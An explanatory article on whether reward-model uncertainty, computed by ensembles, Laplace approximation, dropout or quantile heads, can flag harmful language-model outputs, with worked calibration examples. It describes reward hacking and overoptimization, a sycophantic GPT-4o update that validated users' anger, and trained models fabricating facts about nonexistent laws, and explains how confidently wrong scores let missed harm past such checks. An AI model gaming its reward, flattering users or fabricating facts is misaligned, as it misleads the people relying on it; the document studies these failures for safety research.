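# Reward-model uncertainty as a signal for harmful language-model outputs

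## Reward models, overoptimization and what an uncertainty signal is meant to catch

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer to it (the completion) and gives the completion a numerical score. Developers train it on preference data, in which human raters or AI systems pick the better of two completions of the same prompt. Developers then use the scores to choose among several completions or as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant that avoids harmful output.

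A reward model's score is an estimate from limited data, and some scores are badly wrong. Several methods estimate how uncertain a given score is. They compare scores from an ensemble of reward models, approximate a probability distribution over one model's weights (the Laplace approximation), or rerun one model with random parts switched off (dropout). These uncertainty estimates would help with safety if the harmful completions that a reward model scores too highly tended to have uncertain scores. A developer could then withhold those completions or train the language model to avoid them. This condition combines three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

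### From comparisons to a score

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of completion y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds that either completion is preferred, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scored one is, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(score of the preferred completion − score of the other). A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, while a pair ranked the wrong way round with the same gap has a loss of 2.13.

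Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, one can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which answer is better, and two reward models can give a completion very different scores while ranking the completions for every prompt identically. This kind of error is also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is off by a constant and still orders all outputs exactly as the true reward does. A scoring error matters when it puts a completion in the wrong place relative to the alternatives for the same prompt.

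There are two common ways to use the scores. Both start from the reference policy, which is the language model before anyone optimises it against the reward model ("policy" here just means the model's probability distribution over completions). Best-of-n draws n completions from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

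maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over completions sampled from the new policy π, of the log ratio of each completion's probability under π to its probability under the old policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how strong the penalty for divergence is. Best-of-n has no β, but its divergence grows with n and is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 for n = 256.

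The penalised objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* back in: for each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing in the first term depends on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same formula (their β is the inverse of this one) to imitate ideal reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 sampled completions per prompt.

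Because of the exponential, a completion that the reference policy almost never produces can dominate if its score is even slightly higher than the rest and β is small enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible completions and illustrative values throughout. Their reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Putting these numbers into the formula for π* gives the following:

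| Policy | Share of the rare, bad completion | Mean score | Mean true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| β = 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The score improves throughout. True acceptability improves at first, because the optimisation drops the mediocre second completion, but collapses once the rare completion dominates.

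### Overoptimization

Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Measuring it requires knowing the true quality of many completions, and human ratings at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

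As optimization increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. This happened under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the form of this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward began to fall later.

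*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an overoptimized completion from a language model after long training against a proxy reward model. The prompt asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The part of the reply shown in the paper names no company and soon degenerates into a loop about ensuring "quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored the reply 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

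The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards, and gold reward doesn't always rise and then fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran reinforcement learning on newer models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with an ordinary KL penalty. Gold reward flattened out and barely declined, though by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. More data helps, but slowly. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number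 of comparisons.

The KL penalty penalises any move away from the reference policy equally, whether toward a better answer or toward gibberish. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. An uncertainty signal could allow the penalty to target completions whose scores are unreliable, and the same experiments suggest that such completions exist. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same size for every completion, and gold reward were also normally distributed, optimisation would raise gold reward by less than the proxy reward but would never lower it. Gold reward did fall, so this kind of noise cannot be the full explanation. The researchers' best explanation is that optimisation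 pushes the policy toward completions unlike the reward model's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. A reward model that could detect how far a completion was from its training data might give some warning of this.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty here can be epistemic or aleatoric, and only epistemic uncertainty concerns unfamiliar inputs. It comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the preferences themselves. If half of all raters prefer a blunt answer and half prefer a gentle one, collecting more comparisons won't remove the disagreement.

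*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, describes the standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. This method uses many reward models that fit the training data about equally well, each of which predicts the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The total variance of the rater's choice is the variance of those predictions across models (epistemic) plus the average of the variances that the individual predictions imply for the choice (aleatoric). For example, if every model predicts 50% for a pair, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric because the predictions don't differ. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

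The usual Bradley-Terry model treats the underlying reward as a fixed function and assigns all aleatoric uncertainty to the rater's choice, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. Some methods instead let the reward itself vary, so their "uncertainty" also includes disagreement among raters. The epistemic part is the one that matters for catching reward errors. Rater noise is a different problem. When Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy raters, 33.6% of the labels changed, but the reward models still improved with more comparisons along much the same curve.

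### Harmful, wrongly scored, uncertain

A completion can be harmful, its score can be wrong, and its score can be uncertain, but none of these properties implies another.

A harmful reply does not necessarily get a wrong or uncertain score. If the preference data contained many replies with plain instructions for a familiar kind of crime, and raters always rejected them, the reward model correctly gives a similar reply a low score with little uncertainty. Uncertainty can also occur without error or harm. Several reward models might give widely different scores to a good poem in a dialect that the training data hardly covers, even though their average is about right.

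Reward models often give wrong scores to harmless outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in goblin metaphors in its models to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without those words. A wrong score can also come with low uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues show two real replies that are bad but not dangerous. One is off-topic, and only one reward model rates it highly, so comparing it with the others exposes the mistake. The other is wordy and doesn't answer the question, yet every model in the ensemble rates it highly.

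Harmful completions that already have a low score need no flag, even if the score is uncertain, because best-of-n will pass over them and reinforcement learning will make them rarer. A signal is needed for missed harm, which is a harmful completion that the reward model scores well. Uncertainty can help with missed harm only when the good score is also uncertain, as it might be for a dangerous reply in an odd format that the raters never saw.

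A reward model can also miss harm while its uncertainty is low, most likely because people like the harmful completion. OpenAI reported that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to please), and that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company thinks may have contributed. If users reliably approve of flattery, a reward model that scores flattery highly has learned its data correctly, and more clicks of the same kind would lower its uncertainty further. Epistemic uncertainty measures doubt about what raters prefer, not about whether they should prefer it. The proxy-and-gold experiments would not detect this problem either, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because their gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth,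 so the labels cannot be wrong.

Wang and colleagues found a possible example of each kind of missed harm in their probes, if false information counts as harm. One of their two proxies scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and language models trained against it made up facts about nonexistent laws, studies and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. The other proxy did not favor invented details, so comparing the two could in principle flag the problem. But when a user suggested a wrong answer, both proxies scored replies that went along with it about as highly as replies that didn't, while the gold reward was clearly lower for the replies that went along. Because both proxies miss this error, comparing them would reveal little.

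Using uncertainty to catch harm that the reward model misses therefore requires checking three claims. One is that the more uncertain a completion's score is, the further it is from the truth on average. Some methods assume this. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the reward's error.

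Even if a reward model's uncertainty tracks its errors very well, it may not flag harm. To do that, uncertainty must be higher for harmful completions than for harmless ones among those with good scores. The errors it tracks may instead mostly concern length, formatting and other features unrelated to harm.

A third claim is that penalising uncertainty makes harm rarer. Testing it means comparing how many harmful completions a language model produces when optimised against a reward lowered for uncertainty (an approach known as pessimism) and when optimised against the plain reward. A good detector doesn't guarantee less harm, because optimisation moves the language model toward completions on which nobody tested the detector. A penalty could also raise average quality by suppressing gibberish while leaving rare harms as frequent as before. Or it might reduce harm just by keeping the model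 close to familiar text, even if the uncertainty score couldn't identify individual harmful completions.

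## Computing the uncertainty of a reward score

Testing any of these claims requires measuring how uncertain a reward score is. Most methods do this by estimating how much the score would vary across reward models that fit the same comparisons about equally well. A limited set of comparisons allows many such models, and if they would give a completion very different scores, the score from any one of them is unreliable. Ensembles, the Laplace approximation and dropout are three ways to produce such models or to estimate the spread of their scores.

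### Ensembles

To use an ensemble, a developer trains M reward models for the same task, scores the completion with each, and takes the mean and standard deviation:

r̄(x, y) = (1/M) Σ r_m(x, y)

u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_m(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (M − 1) )

The members of an ensemble must be trained differently, or they would be identical. A reward model has two parts: a transformer, which turns the prompt and completion into a list of numbers (the embedding), and an output head, often a single linear layer, which turns the embedding into a score. Eisenstein and colleagues varied both parts. They pretrained five transformers from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each transformer five times on the reward task with different seeds. This gave 25 reward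 models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five. The ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Varying only the fine-tuning seed is cheaper, and some developers also train each member on a different random resample of the preference data.

An ensemble needs even fewer parameters if its members share a transformer. In a head ensemble, the members differ only in their output heads. In a LoRA ensemble, each member also has its own adapter, a small trainable addition to the transformer's weights. The adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of two smaller matrices, one tall and thin, the other short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the two smaller matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the weight matrix.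 *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives parameter counts for each design. The table applies them to an illustrative ensemble with M = 5 members, P = 7 billion parameters in the transformer, A = 20 million in each adapter and L = 4,096 in each head.

| Members differ in | Parameters to store | Illustrative total | Transformer passes per completion |
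|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or fine-tuning seed | M(P + L) | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapter and head | P + M(A + L) | 7.1 billion | 5 |
| Head only | P + M·L | 7.0 billion | 1 |

LoRA saves memory but not scoring time, because each adapter changes the computation throughout the transformer. With three members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had enough memory to run reinforcement learning against adapters but not against separate reward models. They found that adapters worked poorly on a transformer that had never been trained to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole transformer with several heads on one preference dataset. They then gave each member its own adapter and trained that member on another preference dataset.

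Sharing an embedding also makes the members more alike, because the heads' scores cannot differ over anything the embedding leaves out. The heads may also converge on the same answer, so *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that pulls each head toward its own random starting weights. Data that strongly constrain a weight outweigh the penalty and bring the heads into agreement. Without such data, the heads stay near their different starting points and their scores spread out, roughly as an epistemic uncertainty estimate should.

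LoRA members have a similar problem, because each adapter's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter initially changes nothing. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates and suspected that the members were too similar. To make the members more diverse, they stack the A matrices and train for a high ratio of nuclear norm (the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values) to Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The ratio is higher when the rows point in different directions. For two adapters with one row of length 1 each, it is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

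That term spreads out the weights, which is not quite the same as spreading out the scores where data are scarce. Their main training loss also applies to the average of the members' scores, not to each score separately. One member's score for a familiar completion could therefore rise while another's fell by the same amount, without changing this loss. Disagreement in such an ensemble does not necessarily mean that the completion is new.

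Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of how much scores vary across training seeds. If members' scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five members is typically off by about a third of the true value, and one computed from three members by nearly half. Some of the difference between two completions' estimated uncertainties is therefore due to which seeds the developer happened to use.

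### Removing the prompt offset

The standard deviation of raw scores can badly misstate uncertainty, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows each ensemble member's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. Suppose one member scores two completions 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict that raters prefer the first completion 73% of the time, yet the standard deviation of their scores for that completion is 3.5. Taking the lowest score would be no better, since it would always come from the first member. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum meaningless if the constants differ between members.

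Their correction is to add a small penalty to the training loss for each pair:

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the preferred completion, y⁻ is the other, and η is a small positive number. Adding a constant to both scores changes their sum but not their gap, so the penalty is smallest for only one constant, the one that makes the scores sum to zero. In the example, both members' scores would move to 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook.

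The penalty acts only on training prompts, and nothing guarantees that members will choose matching constants on new ones. A second correction works on the prompt being scored. For each member, subtract its score for a reference completion of the same prompt:

d_m(x, y) = r_m(x, y) − r_m(x, y_ref)

The uncertainty is then the standard deviation of the d_m. Any constant a member added cancels exactly. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the reward of reference completions in this way during reinforcement learning, mainly to stop the training from becoming too cautious, but the subtraction also removes the offset. The references can be any acceptable answers, such as human-written ones or samples from the reference policy.

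If ensemble members disagree about the reference completion's score, subtracting that score affects the uncertainty estimate for every other completion of the prompt. Averaging over several references reduces this effect. In best-of-n, the n candidates can serve as the references, so subtracting each member's mean score over them requires no extra sampling.

Models trained on labels for single completions, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no free constant, so their scores need no correction. This includes cost models trained on yes-or-no harm labels, but a cost model trained on comparisons has the same free constant as a reward model.

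### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only one training run, whereas an ensemble needs several. It estimates how far the trained weights can move before the model fits the data noticeably worse.

1. Find the best-fit weights θ̂. These minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights:

 L(θ) = Σ −log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

The penalty corresponds to a prior in which each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/α, where α is the prior precision. The posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, is proportional to exp(−L(θ)).

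2. Approximate the loss near θ̂ by a parabola. The slope at the minimum is zero, so the first term that matters is the curvature:

 L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. Substituting the quadratic approximation of the loss into exp(−L(θ)) gives a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its value in θ̂, the narrower the range of values that weight is likely to have.

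3. Approximate the score by a straight line in the weights. With g as the gradient of the score with respect to the weights,

 r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ̂(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

4. Read off the variance. A linear function of normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed, so the score has mean r_θ̂(x, y) and variance gᵀH⁻¹g.

The obstacle is the size of the Hessian H, which has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply the method only to the roughly 512 weights in a reward model's output head, so they can compute the Hessian exactly. They also note that computing the full matrix takes a pass over the whole dataset, and that the result may not be a valid curvature matrix for a minimum.

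For a linear head, the score is r = θᵀz, where z is the embedding. The gradient g is then simply z, and step 3 is exact. The Hessian has a readable form:

H = αI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, where w = p(1 − p)

Here I is the identity matrix and p is the model's predicted probability for the rater's choice. Each training pair adds curvature along the direction in which its two completions differ. The weight w is 0.25 when the model gives both completions the same score and about 0.01 when it predicts the choice with 99% confidence, because a comparison that is easy to predict adds little information.

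*RewardUQ* sets every w to 1 to avoid recomputing the sum whenever the model is updated. This overstates the curvature from the data at least fourfold, so where data are plentiful the standard deviation is at most half what it should be. A developer can't correct this by multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant, because the curvature is overstated fourfold for evenly matched pairs and a hundredfold for obvious ones.

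Zhang, Ton and colleagues derive a similar formula differently. Their uncertainty is b√(zᵀD⁻¹z), where b is a constant for a given dataset and confidence level, and D is αI plus the sum of zzᵀ over every completion in the training data. They argue that it makes sense to look for unreliability in the head, because the transformer learned its embeddings from a vast amount of text while the head learned only from the preference data. They prove that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the estimate by at most this uncertainty plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so the bound isn't guaranteed for real ones. A developer can invert D once in advance, and computing the uncertainty for each new completion then takes about d² multiplications, where d is the length of the embedding. For d = 4,096, that is about 17 million, far fewer than the transformer needs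 to compute the embedding.

The two formulas give different results in a case that matters for harm. H is computed from the differences between paired completions, and D from the completions themselves. Suppose every training pair about poisons compared one dangerous answer with another. Their shared dangerous content would cancel in z⁺ − z⁻, so under H its weight would remain as uncertain as before training. Under D, the content would count as familiar, even though no rater had compared a dangerous answer with a safe one.

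The prompt offset also affects the Laplace method because of the same cancellation. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both completions in a pair, so the data never reduce the uncertainty in its weight, and that uncertainty inflates the variance of every score for the prompt. Comparing with a reference completion again fixes this, using (z − z_ref)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z_ref) in place of zᵀH⁻¹z.

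Applying Laplace to the head alone treats the embedding as fixed, so it captures uncertainty about how much each feature should count but not about whether these are the right features. Yang and colleagues instead applied Laplace to the LoRA weights of a 70-million-parameter reward model after ordinary training. Computing the gradient g then requires backpropagating through the transformer, and H covers far more weights, so the method needs a further approximation. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one, which represents the curvature for each adapter matrix as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix of 8 × 4,096 adapter weights, the full curvature block has about 1.07 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 17 million.

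Even so, memory remains a problem for Laplace. Samplawski and colleagues measured several methods on a question-answering task, using language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the methods had the same peak memory use as a single adapter because they computed their samples one after another. Laplace used much more memory, and its use grew quickly with model size. It also took longer than a single ordinary pass.

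Yang and colleagues also combine Laplace with ensembles. They treat the members as independent, average their scores, and give the average a variance of (1/M²) Σ Λ_m, where Λ_m is the Laplace variance of member m. With five members of equal variance, this is one-fifth of each member's variance. The formula leaves out disagreement between the members' best-fit scores. If four members scored a completion 0 and the fifth scored it 10, the combined uncertainty would still be small if each member's variance was small. Treating the members as equally plausible models would instead give a variance equal to the average of the Λ_m plus the variance of the best-fit scores.

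### A familiar harm and an unfamiliar pattern

The Laplace formula shows what makes a score uncertain. An illustrative reward model could have a linear head, a prior precision of 1 and two features. The first feature is 1 if a completion gives clear, numbered steps and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the completion uses knitting-chart notation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the training data contain 943 pairs, mostly about cooking and household repairs, in which one completion has numbered steps and the other doesn't. Raters choose the numbered steps 88% of the time, so the first feature gets a weight of about 2. Each pair adds 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, to the curvature, for a total of 99. No pair contains a knitting chart, so the second feature gets no curvature from the data and its weight stays at 0. Adding the prior precision gives

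H = [100, 0; 0, 1] and H⁻¹ = [0.01, 0; 0, 1].

The reward model now scores two new completions. One gives clear, numbered steps for making a poison. It has only the first feature, so its score is 2 with a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1. The other is a harmless knitting chart, with a score of 0 and a standard deviation of √1 = 1. The harmful completion has the higher score and a tenth of the uncertainty. A filter that withheld the most uncertain completions would therefore remove the knitting chart and allow the poison instructions.

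The variance measures how novel an output is to the model, not how harmful it is. It doesn't depend on whether raters made good choices. Reversing every rater's choice in the dataset would flip the sign of the best-fit weights but leave the curvature, and therefore every uncertainty, unchanged.

A richer embedding could change the result if the unfamiliar feature responded to poisonous ingredients as well as to knitting charts. If the feature's value for the poison recipe were 0.5, the standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 0.51, and a filter might catch the recipe. If the value were 0.05, the standard deviation would rise only to 0.11. Laplace on the head can therefore flag harm that the embedding clearly separates along a direction the comparisons never tested, but adding more cooking comparisons would not help it do so.

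The prior alone also determines the size of the larger uncertainty. Raising the prior precision from 1 to 4 lowers the knitting chart's standard deviation to 0.5 but barely changes the poison recipe's. A threshold such as "withhold anything above 0.8" therefore means little until someone has calibrated it against real errors.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one unit. Each unit is switched off with probability q, the dropout rate, and the remaining units are scaled up by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during scoring. The developer runs the same completion through the reward model K times, with a different random set of units off each time, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores.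 Under a Bayesian interpretation, each pass uses a sample from an approximate posterior over the weights.

The amount of computation depends on where dropout is applied. Samplawski and colleagues applied it in the LoRA adapters at a rate of 0.1 and ran ten passes through the entire model, which was much slower than a single pass. If dropout is applied only after the transformer, the transformer needs to run only once, and only the last few operations are repeated. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, add a linear layer between the embedding and the output head of a reward model for their dropout estimates.

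Lee and colleagues work with pairs of completions, which removes the prompt offset. They separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in the standard way, but use entropy, a measure of unpredictability, instead of variance. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the aleatoric part. However, they mostly use a different measure that deliberately combines the two kinds. This suits their goal of selecting training data, but the combined number can be high just because raters disagree.

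The dropout rate has a direct effect on the answer. For a linear head with dropout applied to the embedding, the variance of the score is

q/(1 − q) · Σ θ_j² z_j²

Here the sum runs over the features. With the same weights, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 triples every standard deviation. Retraining at the higher rate would also change the weights, so the effect in practice would differ somewhat. Adding passes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates. *RewardUQ* chooses the rate and its other settings by testing them on held-out comparisons.

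In the two-feature example, this form of dropout gives nearly the reverse of the Laplace result. At q = 0.1, the poison recipe has a standard deviation of 0.67 because its one active feature has a large weight. The knitting chart has a standard deviation of 0 because switching off a feature with zero weight doesn't change the score. A good soup recipe in numbered steps would also get 0.67, so dropout isn't detecting harm. Doubling the training data would cut the Laplace standard deviation for numbered steps from 0.1 to 0.07 but leave the dropout figure almost unchanged, so dropout here isn't measuring uncertainty that more data could reduce. Dropout inside a deep network is more complicated, and may or may not have the same fault.

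*RewardUQ* also includes a version with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

A language model trained this way therefore has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the model is than the reference policy to produce a completion. *RewardUQ* adds dropout just before the layer that turns the embedding into word probabilities. Each random set of switched-off units gives a slightly different probability for the completion, and so a different implicit reward. The term β log Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them. Long completions may look more uncertain simply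 because their log probability is a sum over more tokens (words or parts of words), which gives dropout more terms to disturb.

None of these estimators is the obvious choice. *RewardUQ* found that the ranking of methods depended on the dataset, the model's size and its prior training.

### Heads that predict a variance

One reward model can output both a mean score and a variance s², which takes a single training run and a single forward pass. But the variance it learns mainly reflects how much raters' judgments vary.

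This follows from the training objective, which assumes that the reward itself fluctuates, with a normal distribution around the predicted mean. The predicted preference probability is the usual Bradley-Terry probability averaged over those fluctuations, and larger variances pull it toward 50%. With a gap of 2 between the mean scores, the model predicts an 88% preference if there is no variance and about 73% if each completion has a variance of 4. Training therefore raises the variance where raters' choices are less predictable than the gap in mean scores suggests. If raters are evenly split, more data will confirm the large variance rather than reduce it. Training doesn't teach the head to predict a large variance for completions unlike anything in the training data, so the variance it extrapolates for them may be small.

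*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the variability among several reward annotations for the same action, and epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks that predict an action's long-term value.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version of the predicted-variance approach. Its reward model outputs a series of quantiles, which are estimates of the values below which given shares of rewards fall. The model is trained with the pinball loss, which for the 90% quantile penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily per unit as one that is too high. This pushes the estimate up until about 90% of the observed rewards lie below it. The median is the score,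 and the uncertainty is half the width of an interval formed by combining neighbouring gaps between quantiles. The developer uses held-out data to choose how many gaps to combine so that the interval covers a target share of the observed rewards.

Predicting quantiles of the reward is appealing largely because it adds little computation. Pan and colleagues think ensembles and repeated passes require too much computation during reinforcement learning. They describe a wide interval between quantiles as a sign that the model is unsure of its score, but in training they treat the width as observation noise. The quantiles describe how rewards vary for a given input, which is largely aleatoric uncertainty. A wide interval could therefore mean that the model lacks data, or that it has correctly learned that ratings of such completions vary.

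The coverage guarantee assumes that new completions are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source. Reinforcement learning changes the source by moving the language model toward completions that score well. The guarantee also applies only to the recorded rewards, which may not reflect harm accurately.

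## Checking whether uncertainty tracks reward-model error

Each of these estimators attaches an uncertainty to a score, but the developer still has to test whether that uncertainty predicts mistakes. The simplest test uses held-out preference pairs, which are rater comparisons that the developer kept out of training. For each pair, the developer records whether the reward model scores the rater's choice higher and how uncertain the gap between the two scores is. The developer then sorts the pairs by uncertainty, splits them into groups and computes the error rate in each. If uncertainty tracks error, the error rate rises from the least uncertain group to the most uncertain.

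A disagreement with the rater isn't always an error by the reward model, though. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect reward model will disagree with 40% of them. Such pairs have small score gaps, so a small gap predicts disagreement without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate is worth computing only if it improves on that prediction. A fair test is whether, among pairs with similar gaps, the more uncertain ones have more errors.

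### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where it predicts an 80% preference for one completion, raters should choose that completion about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The developer sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability and averages the mismatch across bins, weighted by size:

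ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs have an average prediction of 70% and an observed frequency of 65%, and the other 400 have an average prediction of 90% and an observed frequency of 80%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low ECE is weak evidence that uncertainty is higher on the pairs a reward model ranks wrongly. A model that assigns 70% probability to its preferred ranking of every pair and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but those identical probabilities can't separate the right rankings from the wrong ones. ECE is also calculated without the uncertainty estimates, so replacing them with random numbers would not change it.

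*RewardUQ* therefore adds a calibration error for bounds. It uses the uncertainties to set an upper and a lower bound on each preference probability, and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. This detects bounds that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, so bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have zero error despite giving no information about which response is preferred.

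### Confident and wrong

The main test in *RewardUQ* does penalise useless width. It gives each completion an interval from r − k·u to r + k·u, where r is the score, u its uncertainty and k a multiplier that the developer chooses. The ranking of a pair is confident if the two intervals don't overlap, which means that the gap between the scores exceeds k(u₁ + u₂). Each ranking is also right or wrong, which gives four cells. Here they are for an illustrative set of 1,000 pairs:

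| | Confident | Unconfident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 800 |
| Wrong | 40 (4%) | 160 (16%) | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 7% among the confident rankings and 35% among the unconfident ones, so this uncertainty helps predict errors. If it were unrelated to error, the 540 confident rankings would include about 108 errors instead of 40. Flagging every unconfident ranking would catch 80% of the errors but would also flag 300 correct rankings.

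The 40 confident errors matter most for safety. A developer might lower the reward for uncertain completions, withhold them or send them to a second check, but these measures act only where uncertainty is high. They can address the 160 unconfident errors, but a harmful completion that the reward model missed among the 40 confident errors would keep its full reward and get through.

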